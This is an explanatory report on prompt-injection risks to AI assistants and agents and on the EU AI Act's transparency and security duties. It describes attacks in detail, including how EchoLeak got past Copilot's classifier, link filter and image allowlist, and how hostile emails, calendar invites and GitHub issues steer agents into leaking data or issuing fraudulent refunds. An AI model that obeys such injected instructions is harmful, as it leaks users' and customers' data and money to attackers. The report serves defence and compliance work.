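# Securing AI assistants and agents in an organisation beyond transparency compliance

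## How AI assistants are attacked, and why the flaw persists

An AI assistant is a language model that an organisation has connected to its data or software to answer requests. Staff use assistants to summarise email or find documents, and companies also offer them to customers. An AI agent can also plan and take several actions through other software without a person approving each one. These connections make the systems useful, but they also give outsiders a way in. Anyone who can get text to the model, for instance by sending an email, may be able to make it follow instructions the organisation never gave. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Transparency duties, which require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, do not prevent it because the attacker already knows the system is AI.

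### From text to action

A language model takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In an assistant, the surrounding software starts the prompt with the developer's standing instructions, which set out the assistant's job and rules, then adds the user's request. Often it also searches the organisation's files and adds relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives all of this as one run of text.

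The model relies on other software to open a database or send an email. It writes a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something, in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. An agent may repeat this loop many times before it finishes a task, reading new text each time. Every call runs with whatever access the organisation gave the assistant's account.

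A hypothetical mail-order firm has a support assistant that answers 1,000 messages a day. It can read the records of 200,000 customers, issue refunds and send email from the firm's own address. No employee approves the individual steps, so it counts as an agent. Most of what it reads is untrusted content, meaning anything an outsider could have written, such as customers' emails, web pages and the results of tool calls. If one message in a thousand is hostile, the firm receives one a day on average.

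### What one hostile email can do

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect if the text sits in content the model reads. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces direct injection to Perez and Ribeiro, who showed in 2022 that an attacker could replace a model's task or make it disclose its hidden instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that hidden text on a web page could override a chatbot's rules. Indirect injection is usually more worrying for an organisation, because the attacker needs no account and no access to the assistant, only a way to put text where the assistant will read it.

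At the mail-order firm, that way is the support mailbox. Suppose someone emails a complaint about a late parcel and adds a routine-sounding request to look up the most recent large orders and include the names and addresses in the reply so the case can be closed. The firm's software puts the email into the prompt. If the model treats the request as part of its task, it writes a tool call for the search. The database returns the records because the assistant's account may read all of them. The model then writes a second call, and the email program sends the list to the attacker. A similar message could trigger a refund for goods that nobody returned, or an email from the firm's genuine address asking other customers to "confirm" their card details. The number of the 200,000 records that could leak this way depends on how many a single search returns and how often the assistant may repeat it.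 Those limits have to be set in the software around the model, and the firm may never have set them.

No program broke any rule here, because the assistant had permission to search, refund and send. Tool misuse means harmful use of a tool that an agent is permitted to use, whether caused by an attacker or by the agent's own mistake, such as issuing a refund twice. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and argues that harm in these systems comes from combining authorised actions rather than from any single one, which makes it hard to detect when each action is checked alone. Chu also notes that if an agent keeps a memory between sessions, a planted document can corrupt that memory and change what the agent does weeks later in an unrelated task.

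Researchers at Miggo Security demonstrated an attack on Google's Gemini assistant, as The Hacker News reported in *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). They sent a target an ordinary calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini an innocent question about the week's meetings. Gemini then read the invitation along with everything else, created a new calendar event, wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into it, and gave the user a harmless answer. In many company set-ups, the attacker could see the new event. The attack used Gemini's normal ability to create events. Google has since fixed the flaw.

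The older name for this pattern is the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program with higher privileges than their own into using those privileges on their behalf. The stranger who wrote to the mail-order firm cannot search its customer database, but can use the email to steer the assistant, which has access.

### The NCSC's argument

Programmers have already solved a similar problem with databases, which accept commands in a language called SQL. If a web shop builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name could read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for that gap. The database treats the text as a value and never executes it, whatever it contains.

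Prompt injection may not be fixable in the same way as SQL injection, though many security professionals assume it is. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because databases handle commands and values differently, which gave engineers a distinction to enforce. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no such distinction between the developer's rules and a stranger's email. In David C's example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model receives that line in the same form as the recruiter's instruction.

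Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks before they reach the model. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a boundary to a technology that lacks one. They can make an attack harder, and the NCSC recommends some of them for that reason, but none gives the guarantee that a parameterised query does. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully removed in the way that SQL injection can be.

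The support mailbox shows why the boundary is hard to draw. Customers write to ask for things, so the mail-order firm cannot tell its model to disregard every request in an email. It needs the model to act on "please refund my broken lamp" and ignore "please include the other customers' addresses". The two requests have the same grammar but differ in what the sender is entitled to, which the model cannot determine from the wording.

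David C's argument is based on how models work, not on measurements. He limits it to current models and says only that the flaw "may" never go away. A future model might have the missing boundary built in. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes Adir Gruss, co-founder of the security company Aim Security, who identifies the same fault, that trusted and untrusted data are handled in one "thought process". Gruss expects that a redesign could fix it, either in the models or in the applications built on them, and researchers have already proposed application designs that separate data from control. The disagreement matters little to an organisation deciding what to connect this year, because on either view no current model can be trusted to distinguish an instruction from quoted text.

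The NCSC's practical advice follows from treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy is a bug that someone can fix, but the model will stay confusable, so the organisation has to limit the damage this can cause. If a model that reads outsiders' text can call a tool, David C suggests planning as though an attacker could use that tool directly. Protection should then come mainly from fixed rules in ordinary software that constrain what the system can do, whatever the model writes. The post includes a simple rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. For the mail-order assistant, this would mean that an email from a customer gives it access only to that customer's orders. Refunds would need a separate rule, because a customer may ask for a refund but has no power to grant one.

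These measures will leave some residual risk, and the NCSC does not assume that every organisation can accept it. The post concludes that if a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model. It supports this warning with the history of SQL injection, which was known in the 1990s. Attacks peaked only around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies now add language models to most applications without designing for prompt injection.

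### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a widely used office product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. Aim Security's researchers found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is their own account.

The attacker sent an employee an email. It could come from any address, contained no malware and never mentioned AI or Copilot; it read as instructions to the recipient. To answer the employee's questions, Copilot could search their mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats for relevant passages. The attacker made the email more likely to be retrieved by repeating the instructions under headings on common office subjects, such as staff induction and leave. Once Copilot had retrieved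 the email, it followed the instructions to put the most sensitive information it had in view into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically requested the image from that address, which sent the information to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had put several controls in the way of such an attack, and the researchers got past each of them:

- A classifier should have caught the injected instructions, but it missed an email that seemed to address a human being.
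- A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It did not recognise an alternative way of writing them.
- The page could load images only from an approved list of sites. One of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request.

The email also included an instruction to its "recipient" not to mention the email, for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. An employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

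EchoLeak is usually called a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. But as Reddy and Gujral describe it, the attack does require the employee to use Copilot at least occasionally, because Copilot retrieves the email in response to a question. That requirement offers little protection in an organisation that has paid for Copilot.

The attack could have leaked anything in the model's context at that moment: the chat history, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the company. Such a leak is serious, but it would not include all the organisation's data, because Copilot can access only what the employee can. The record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organisations rate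 it as a network attack that needs no privileges or user action and causes a high loss of confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because it judged that the damage spreads beyond the flawed component and that the attacker could also tamper with some data.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The repair took about five months. According to Gruss, whom Goldman interviewed, Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 but found further problems in May, and part of the delay came from finding the right teams to handle such a new kind of flaw. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. Ravia knew of no setting that an administrator could have changed to prevent the attack, which is a concern for any organisation that buys its assistant as a service. Customers could only have limited what an attacker could steal, by restricting what each employee,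 and therefore Copilot, could open.

Nobody has reported that a criminal used EchoLeak. Microsoft wrote in its advisory that the flaw had not been exploited in the wild, according to SC Media, and told Goldman that customers were unaffected. Three days after disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none". These statements deserve some weight, but they rest largely on what Microsoft could see. The attack ran inside Microsoft's service and hid its own source, so customers had little chance of noticing it. The detailed account of the attack also comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and Reddy and Gujral worked from published material without reproducing the attack. Microsoft did confirm the flaw, and gave it the higher of the two scores.

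### The same attack by other routes

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Copilot that was reported in February 2024, before EchoLeak. An email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". He identifies a "lethal trifecta" behind them: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can supply, and a way of sending data out. The mail-order assistant has all three, and it can send data out through email, which it uses all day in its ordinary work. The researchers who found EchoLeak had to find a route out through images and a Teams service, but an attacker targeting the mail-order firm could just ask the assistant to reply with the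 data.

Blocking one route for data theft has not blocked the others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the ShadowLeak attack, in which an email with invisible instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail inbox for sensitive data and send it to the attacker's web address. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might show no trace of it. OpenAI fixed this vulnerability in August 2025.

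A year after EchoLeak, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed another command-injection flaw that could leak data from Copilot. Microsoft again reported that it had fixed the problem and that nobody had exploited it. *SearchLeak* (2026), by researchers at Varonis, describes how one click on a link could expose emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. The attack combined an injection with two long-familiar kinds of web bug. A third leak, through a crafted web address, followed in August 2026, according to the AI-written summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Microsoft patched each of these flaws, but each patch dealt with a particular route, and the model remained prone to taking instructions from what it reads.

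All of these examples come from researchers, but some criminals now attack assistants too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers research that the security company Barracuda published on 7 October 2026 on phishing emails that carry an attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. In one real-world example, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task, changing a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. In another, the attacker tried to make a support bot reveal its configuration by claiming that the bot was in maintenance mode. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, or how often the assistants followed the instructions.

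## What the law requires, and what it leaves to the organisation

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide AI assistants to people in the European Union to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a briefing from an Irish law firm, describes this duty as one of the first under the Act that most organisations will have to meet. An organisation can meet it in full and still be open to every attack described so far. Other EU laws require security, but most apply only to certain sectors, products or uses, and none prescribes particular controls against prompt injection.

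### The four duties of Article 50

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses one professionally. Article 50 gives two duties to each, as another law firm's briefing, DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), explains:

- Providers of systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI.
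- Providers of systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect it as artificial.
- Deployers of systems that infer emotions, or that sort people into categories by their faces, voices or other biometric data, must tell the people exposed to them.
- Deployers who make deepfakes, or publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must disclose that the content is artificial. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

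The transparency obligations are meant to help people make informed decisions and judge how far to rely on AI, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

All four duties now apply, but the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms that systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. A chatbot launched in 2025 therefore had to start identifying itself in August but may send unmarked text until December. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

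The Commission published its guidelines on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties took effect. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but William Fry expects them to shape what regulators look for from the start. Under the guidelines, an agent that books, buys, negotiates or handles correspondence must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot predict whether an agent will interact with people, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to do so.

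A provider may skip the notice where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. A chatbot on a consumer helpdesk does not qualify, since customers may think a person is replying. An assistant that only trained employees use may qualify. Where the notice is required, a line in the terms and conditions or a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough. The marking duty does not cover source code, messages that pass only between machines, or an agent's intermediate steps that no person is meant to see. Tool calls, through which a hijacked assistant does its damage, are usually steps of this kind.

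Some US states have narrower disclosure laws. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under it. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in consumer transactions to say so when a customer clearly asks, with stricter rules for some dealings in licensed occupations. Maine's 2025 law requires a notice where a chatbot used in trade could lead a reasonable consumer to believe it was human. A firm that clearly identifies its assistant at the start of every conversation would probably satisfy all three. Like Article 50, these rules against deceiving consumers do not require the firm to protect its chatbot from deceptive customers.

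### A perfect notice and a hostile email

Suppose the mail-order firm sells to customers in the EU and built its support assistant itself, on a model it rents from an AI company. It runs the assistant under its own name, so it is both the provider and the deployer. As the provider, it must tell customers that they are dealing with AI and put machine-readable marks in the assistant's replies. If it had bought a finished assistant sold under a vendor's name, the vendor would owe these duties instead. The deployers' duties do not apply, because the assistant does not analyse anyone's voice or face and its replies go to individual customers.

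Even if the firm does all this perfectly, the email about the late parcel can still work exactly as it did before. The reply containing the stolen list would open with a plain statement that it comes from an AI system acting for the firm, and carry a valid mark showing that it is AI-generated.

The notice does not stop the attack because it removes none of the assistant's access. It could even help the attacker. If the hostile email makes the assistant write to other customers and ask them to "confirm" their card details, those messages will also carry the notice, which names the firm as the party the agent acts for even though a stranger is supplying the instructions. A customer who has learned to look for the notice may trust the messages more.

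Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) also point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that if an attacker can impersonate an agent, people cannot tell which system they are dealing with, and the provider can no longer deliver the disclosure that the law requires. Transparency therefore depends partly on security, which disclosure does not provide.

### The laws that require security

Several EU laws require organisations to protect their systems. Nannini and colleagues and *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a guide from the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, both sort these laws by what an agent does and who uses it, because the technology inside the agent rarely determines which laws apply.

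| Law | Who must comply | Security duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Make the system accurate, robust and resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, output or performance | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | Same dates as Article 15 |
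| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Evaluate and attack-test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering | 2 August 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Anyone who processes personal data within the law's scope | Take technical and organisational measures that suit the risk, and test them regularly | 25 May 2018 |
| NIS2 Directive | Essential and important entities in listed sectors, such as energy, transport and health | Manage cyber risk, including risk from suppliers, and report significant incidents | Member states had to apply it from 18 October 2024 |
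| DORA | Banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial entities | Manage and test the resilience of their IT, control supplier risk and report major incidents | 17 January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and hardware products with a data connection | Design products securely, handle vulnerabilities and report those that attackers exploit | Reporting from 11 September 2026; the main duties from 11 December 2027 |

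The first two dates are new. The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and guidance from earlier this year still gives that date. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products were due to apply from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, postponed both. It entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date, in August 2028, is for AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models began, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

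Most of the table does not apply to the mail-order firm. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Act subjects customer-service agents that look up orders and process refunds only to the transparency duties of Article 50. The assistant would become high-risk if the firm let it assess customers' creditworthiness, for instance to decide who may pay in instalments. Articles 15 and 26 would then apply to the firm from December 2027. A shop that sells its own ordinary goods is not a financial entity under DORA, nor is it in a sector that NIS2 covers, though a large online marketplace for other sellers would be. Article 55 binds the model's supplier, whose tests may make the model harder to fool but do not cover the firm's mailbox, database or refund system.

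That leaves Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers the 200,000 customer records. If an attacker uses a hostile email to extract some of them, the firm will have to explain why one customer's message could reach everyone else's data. The article leaves the choice of measures to the firm. It also concerns only personal data, so it may not cover a fraudulent refund that costs the firm money but exposes nobody's details.

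Spain's data protection authority gave a more specific test for agents in its February 2026 guidance, which Nannini and colleagues describe. Under its "rule of 2", derived from Willison's lethal trifecta, an agent should not do all three of these things without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action that affects people. The mail-order assistant does all three. One national authority's guidance does not settle what the GDPR requires across the EU, but a firm that suffered a leak would be in an awkward position if it had ignored a published test that its assistant plainly failed. The authority also said that an agent's autonomy does not shift responsibility away from the organisation that decides what it is for.

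### When Cyber Resilience Act conformity counts

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to whoever makes a product, so it would affect the mail-order firm mainly through its suppliers. Mishcon de Reya expects most agents to fall within the Act's scope, but Nannini and colleagues note that an agent offered purely as a web service may fall outside it unless the agent is part of distributed software or connected hardware. Their reading stays closer to the Act's definition of a product. The Act clearly covers a coding agent that customers install on their computers, but it is unclear whether it covers an assistant they reach only through a browser.

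A supplier whose product falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act can use its work on one to satisfy part of the other. According to Mishcon de Reya, a high-risk agent that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act counts as compliant with Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act limits this to the cybersecurity part of Article 15 and sets three conditions: the product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, the manufacturer must meet its requirements for handling vulnerabilities, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 demands. The provider must deal with accuracy and robustness separately.

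The condition about the declaration matters for agents. Nannini and colleagues found that the general standards planned under the Cyber Resilience Act cover familiar problems such as access control, cryptography and insecure default settings, but not prompt injection or privilege escalation through a chain of tools. They also found that no standard for AI agents as a product type is in preparation. A supplier that followed only the general standards would still have to show how its agent withstands injected instructions.

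The AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and for most high-risk uses it lets providers assess themselves. For certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as "important" or "critical", that Act's stricter procedure governs the cybersecurity part. These rules don't directly help the mail-order firm, because its assistant is not high-risk. If a vendor says its product complies with the Cyber Resilience Act, the firm learns something about the vendor's ordinary software security but should still ask about injection.

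### Privilege limits and the draft standard

The AI Act regulates AI systems and does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues stress that the requirements depend heavily on how an agent is used. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk and must meet the full set of requirements, while one that summarises meeting notes may have to meet only Article 50, even if both run on the same model with the same kind of tools. They therefore advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

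Their most useful conclusion for security is about Article 15, which requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter how a system behaves. They argue that to meet this requirement for an agent, the provider has to enforce limits in the software that connects the model to its tools, by leaving forbidden actions out of what the model can request. Instructing the model not to delete files, for example, is not enough. An agent that summarises email should get a connection that can read the inbox but cannot send or delete anything. They add that each type of action should have its own permissions, that permissions should narrow when the input comes from a less trusted source, and that logs should distinguish the user's actions from the AI's.

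The NCSC gave much the same advice in December 2025, based on how language models process text. Nannini and colleagues base it on the wording of the Act, which gives a security team another argument when it asks for engineering time. But Article 15 does not mention tools or permissions, and their conclusion is an inference from the Act's requirements about what any standard would have to contain. They worked from drafts of January 2026, most of them confidential, and no authority had announced an enforcement action under the Act when they wrote.

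They also conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. A provider assesses a system before release and must show that it stays within the assessed limits. An agent that accumulates memory or finds new ways to combine its tools may exceed those limits without anyone changing its code, and testing every possibility in advance is not realistic. If an agent can choose among *k* tools at each of *n* steps, it has up to *kⁿ* possible sequences. The mail-order assistant, with three tools and five steps, has at most 3⁵, or 243. With ten tools it would have up to 100,000, not counting differences in what it writes in each call. The Omnibus has since given providers of high-risk systems more time to deal with this problem.

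The standard that should turn Article 15 into testable requirements, *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing it at the Commission's request. A provider that follows it will gain a legal presumption of conformity only after the Commission has cited the final version in the EU's Official Journal. The draft went out for public comment on 7 May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, accepted comments until 15 July.

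The published draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 does not name. It also states that nobody can eliminate AI-specific security risks, in line with the NCSC's view of residual risk. Its main list of measures follows the attacks in Article 15, such as poisoned training data and inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. These measures take up about eleven pages, while the clause on threats to generative models takes up about one. The draft requires adversarial testing. Providers of systems that are not high-risk may also use the draft, so the mail-order firm could borrow from it voluntarily.

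The final text of prEN 18282 may not improve much on the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut for delayed AI standards. If the public enquiry goes well, the standards bodies can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next edition. If prEN 18282 takes that route, criticism of its short treatment of language models would have to wait. Nannini and colleagues warn that the planned standards deal substantively only with prompt injection and privilege management, two of five categories of threat to agents. Attacks that pass between several agents are among the gaps.

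### How compliance differs from security practice

How much compliance overlaps with security work depends on the law. Article 50 has almost no overlap, but Article 15 and the GDPR have a good deal.

Mishcon de Reya observes that the legal duties focus mainly on risks to users and outsiders, whereas a company's security staff are used to protecting the company. A leak of customer addresses is both a legal and a security concern. A series of false refunds at the mail-order firm is a security failure from the first payment, whether or not any customer suffers, because the firm bears the loss.

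Legal duties and security work also have different triggers. Legal duties depend on the use, the sector and the organisation's role, so the mail-order assistant is a fairly light case under the AI Act. It is a serious case for a security team, because strangers can write to it and it can search a large database, move money and send email. A high-risk system that ranks exam papers, has no tools and reads only text from a trusted source could need far more legal work but give an injected instruction less to exploit. An organisation that set its security budget by legal risk category would wrongly spend more on securing the exam system than the assistant.

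Companies prove compliance largely through documents, such as a notice that meets the guidelines, a risk assessment, a technical file and a declaration of conformity. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. Under Article 50, a company that signs the Commission-backed code of practice on AI-generated content can expect regulators to focus on whether it has carried out the code's measures. A security team, by contrast, has to find out whether an attack works. Even with a complete technical file, the support assistant could still send customer records to a tester's address. The draft standard would bring compliance closer to security testing, since it requires tests with acceptance criteria as well as documentation.

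The timetables for compliance and security differ more than the legal texts suggest. The AI Act requires continuous risk management and monitoring for high-risk systems, and the GDPR requires regular testing. But the provider formally assesses a high-risk system before release and repeats the assessment after a substantial modification. The mail-order firm's disclosure notice could stay the same for years, while its security could change in an afternoon if a developer connected a new tool or a researcher published a new way round a filter. Microsoft repaired Copilot repeatedly in response to attackers' methods, which can change between scheduled reviews.

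Finally, a security team assumes that someone is trying to make the system fail. Article 15 and the GDPR's requirement to protect against unauthorised access are based on the same assumption. Article 50 is mostly about honest misunderstanding, although the guidelines do require machine-readable marks to survive deliberate attacks as well as ordinary editing. Those attacks are meant to pass off AI content as human work, whereas the attacker who writes to the support mailbox wants the assistant to act and has no need to remove its marks.

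### Whether compliance work makes an organisation safer

There is a good argument that compliance work also improves security. Security teams often struggle because nobody can tell them which AI tools the organisation uses or what those tools can reach. Compliance gives them a deadline, a budget and the threat of a fine to justify finding out. William Fry's list of work for Article 50 begins with an inventory of every relevant system and a decision on who is the provider of each. For high-risk systems, the AI Act also requires logs and human oversight, which help an organisation notice and stop an attack. Mishcon de Reya recommends mapping an agent's external actions to find out which laws apply, and a security team could use the same map to see where an injected instruction could do harm.

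The deadline and fine can also draw effort away from security, because the people who can trace an assistant's data flows are often the same people who could restrict its permissions, and they cannot do both at once. The rest of William Fry's list covers the design of notices, a plan for marking and detection, contract terms about marks and a record of decisions. These tasks are sensible for Article 50, but none of them shows whether an assistant will follow a stranger's instructions. Nannini and colleagues propose a sequence of twelve steps for agent providers, one of which is AI-specific cybersecurity.

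An inventory made for Article 50 may also direct attention to the wrong systems, because it will give priority to assistants that talk to the public. An assistant for trained employees may need no notice, since its use of AI is obvious to them, so a compliance team could reasonably put it near the bottom of the list. But EchoLeak attacked one such assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, through an email sent to an employee.

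Neither side has data on how compliance programmes affect the number or severity of successful attacks. The case for compliance is strongest where a law requires an organisation to test and limit its systems, as Article 15 of the AI Act will for high-risk ones, and weak where the law requires only a notice, as the Act does for most customer-service assistants. The inventory is still worth doing once for both compliance and security at the mail-order firm, provided that it records more than Article 50 requires. Besides each assistant's name and the wording of its notice, the firm would have to record who can get text into the model's input and what the model can do in response.

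## Listing the AI tools and deciding what could go wrong

An organisation cannot limit an AI tool it does not know about, so securing AI assistants and agents starts with an inventory. OWASP (2025), an open-source community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, quoted project leader Keren Katz as saying that companies often face attacks on agents without realising that they run any. According to IBM data cited in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting "shadow AI", the AI tools that staff use without approval.

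### Building the inventory

The mail-order firm can find its approved tools in contracts, purchase records and its own developers' projects. Embedded tools are harder to find because suppliers add them to email, helpdesk or accounting software the firm already uses, sometimes in a routine update. Someone therefore has to check the administrator settings of each major product. For unapproved tools, the firm can check expense claims, browser extensions, network traffic to AI companies, and the list of outside apps that employees have allowed to access their mailboxes or files. It should also ask staff which tools they use, and promise not to punish honest answers. Agents are now so easy to obtain or build that they can come into use before anyone is sure they are secure, according to *Cybersecurity of AI agents* (2026), guidance from Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency.

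OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) includes a checklist for recording each agent's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Because of prompt injection, a company also needs to record the content each tool reads and the credentials it holds, such as passwords and access keys. A thief could use those credentials directly, and the company would have to cancel them in an emergency.

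Three of the firm's entries might look like this:

| | Support assistant | Summary feature in the office software | Browser extension that drafts product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it arrived | Approved project | Embedded by the supplier | A marketing employee installed it |
| Owner | Head of customer service | IT manager | Nobody |
| Content it reads | Customers' emails and search results | Staff email, including messages from outsiders, and shared files | Any page open in the browser |
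| Data it reaches | 200,000 customer records | Whatever the employee can open | Whatever the employee's open pages show |
| Actions | Search records, issue refunds, send email | Write summaries and draft replies | Send page text to its maker, fill in forms |
| Credentials | A database account, a payment key and the mailbox login | The employee's own sign-in | The employee's open browser sessions |

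The extension could be a bigger risk than it looks beside the other two tools. If the marketing employee also helps with returns in busy weeks, the extension can read customer records on the screen, and the firm has no contract with its maker.

Traficom divides an agent's tools into those that fetch data, those that act on other systems and those that call other agents. Calls to other agents are easy to leave out of an inventory. If the support assistant could pass questions to an agent that orders stock, an email to the support mailbox might change what the firm buys.

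An inventory goes out of date quickly. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to compare the inventory regularly with the agents actually running, and to deny access to any agent or key not on it. OpenAI adds that an update may allow a read-only connection to change data, so the connection's entry should be reviewed after such an update.

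### The lethal trifecta and the GitHub case

Once the inventory is complete, the firm can use two quick tests to find the entries that need attention first. The older test is the lethal trifecta, from Willison (2025), *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, which advises users to avoid any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (images as well as text) and a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal the data.

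Outside communication is the property people most often overlook. A tool that can send email has it, but so does any tool that can request a web address, load an image or offer the user a link to click. In each of these last three cases, the address can carry stolen data, as the image's address did in the EchoLeak attack.

A flaw in GitHub's connector for AI agents shows how a single product can supply all three properties. GitHub hosts software code in public and private repositories, and anyone can report a problem in a public repository by opening an "issue". The connector is an MCP server, a program that gives an agent tools or data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Through it, a developer's agent could read public issues, read the developer's private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code), all of which are ordinary functions for a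 coding agent. An attacker could write instructions into a public issue and wait for the agent to read them. The agent would then collect material from a private repository and publish it in a pull request. Willison lists the case among flaws that researchers reported, not among known thefts.

Suppliers fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that Willison has collected, usually by blocking the way data could leave. They cannot do this when a customer combines tools from several suppliers. A connector that only reads the firm's files may be harmless until someone gives the same agent a second connector that browses the web. The firm should therefore apply the test to everything an agent can do, not to each connector separately.

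### Meta's Rule of Two

The second test, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), builds on Willison's idea and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. Within a session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: the ability to "process untrustworthy inputs", "access to sensitive systems or private data", and the ability to "change state or communicate externally". If it needs all three without starting a new session with an empty context, it should not act on its own, and a person or some other reliable check must approve what it does.

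Meta's properties are broader than Willison's, though some summaries, including Help Net Security's, treat them as the same. Meta's include changing state, which means altering something that lasts, such as a database record or an account balance. If the mail-order firm removed its assistant's access to customer records and email, leaving it able only to read complaints and issue refunds, the assistant would pass Willison's test because it could no longer access private data or send it out. It would still fail Meta's because it reads strangers' text, reaches the payment system and can move money.

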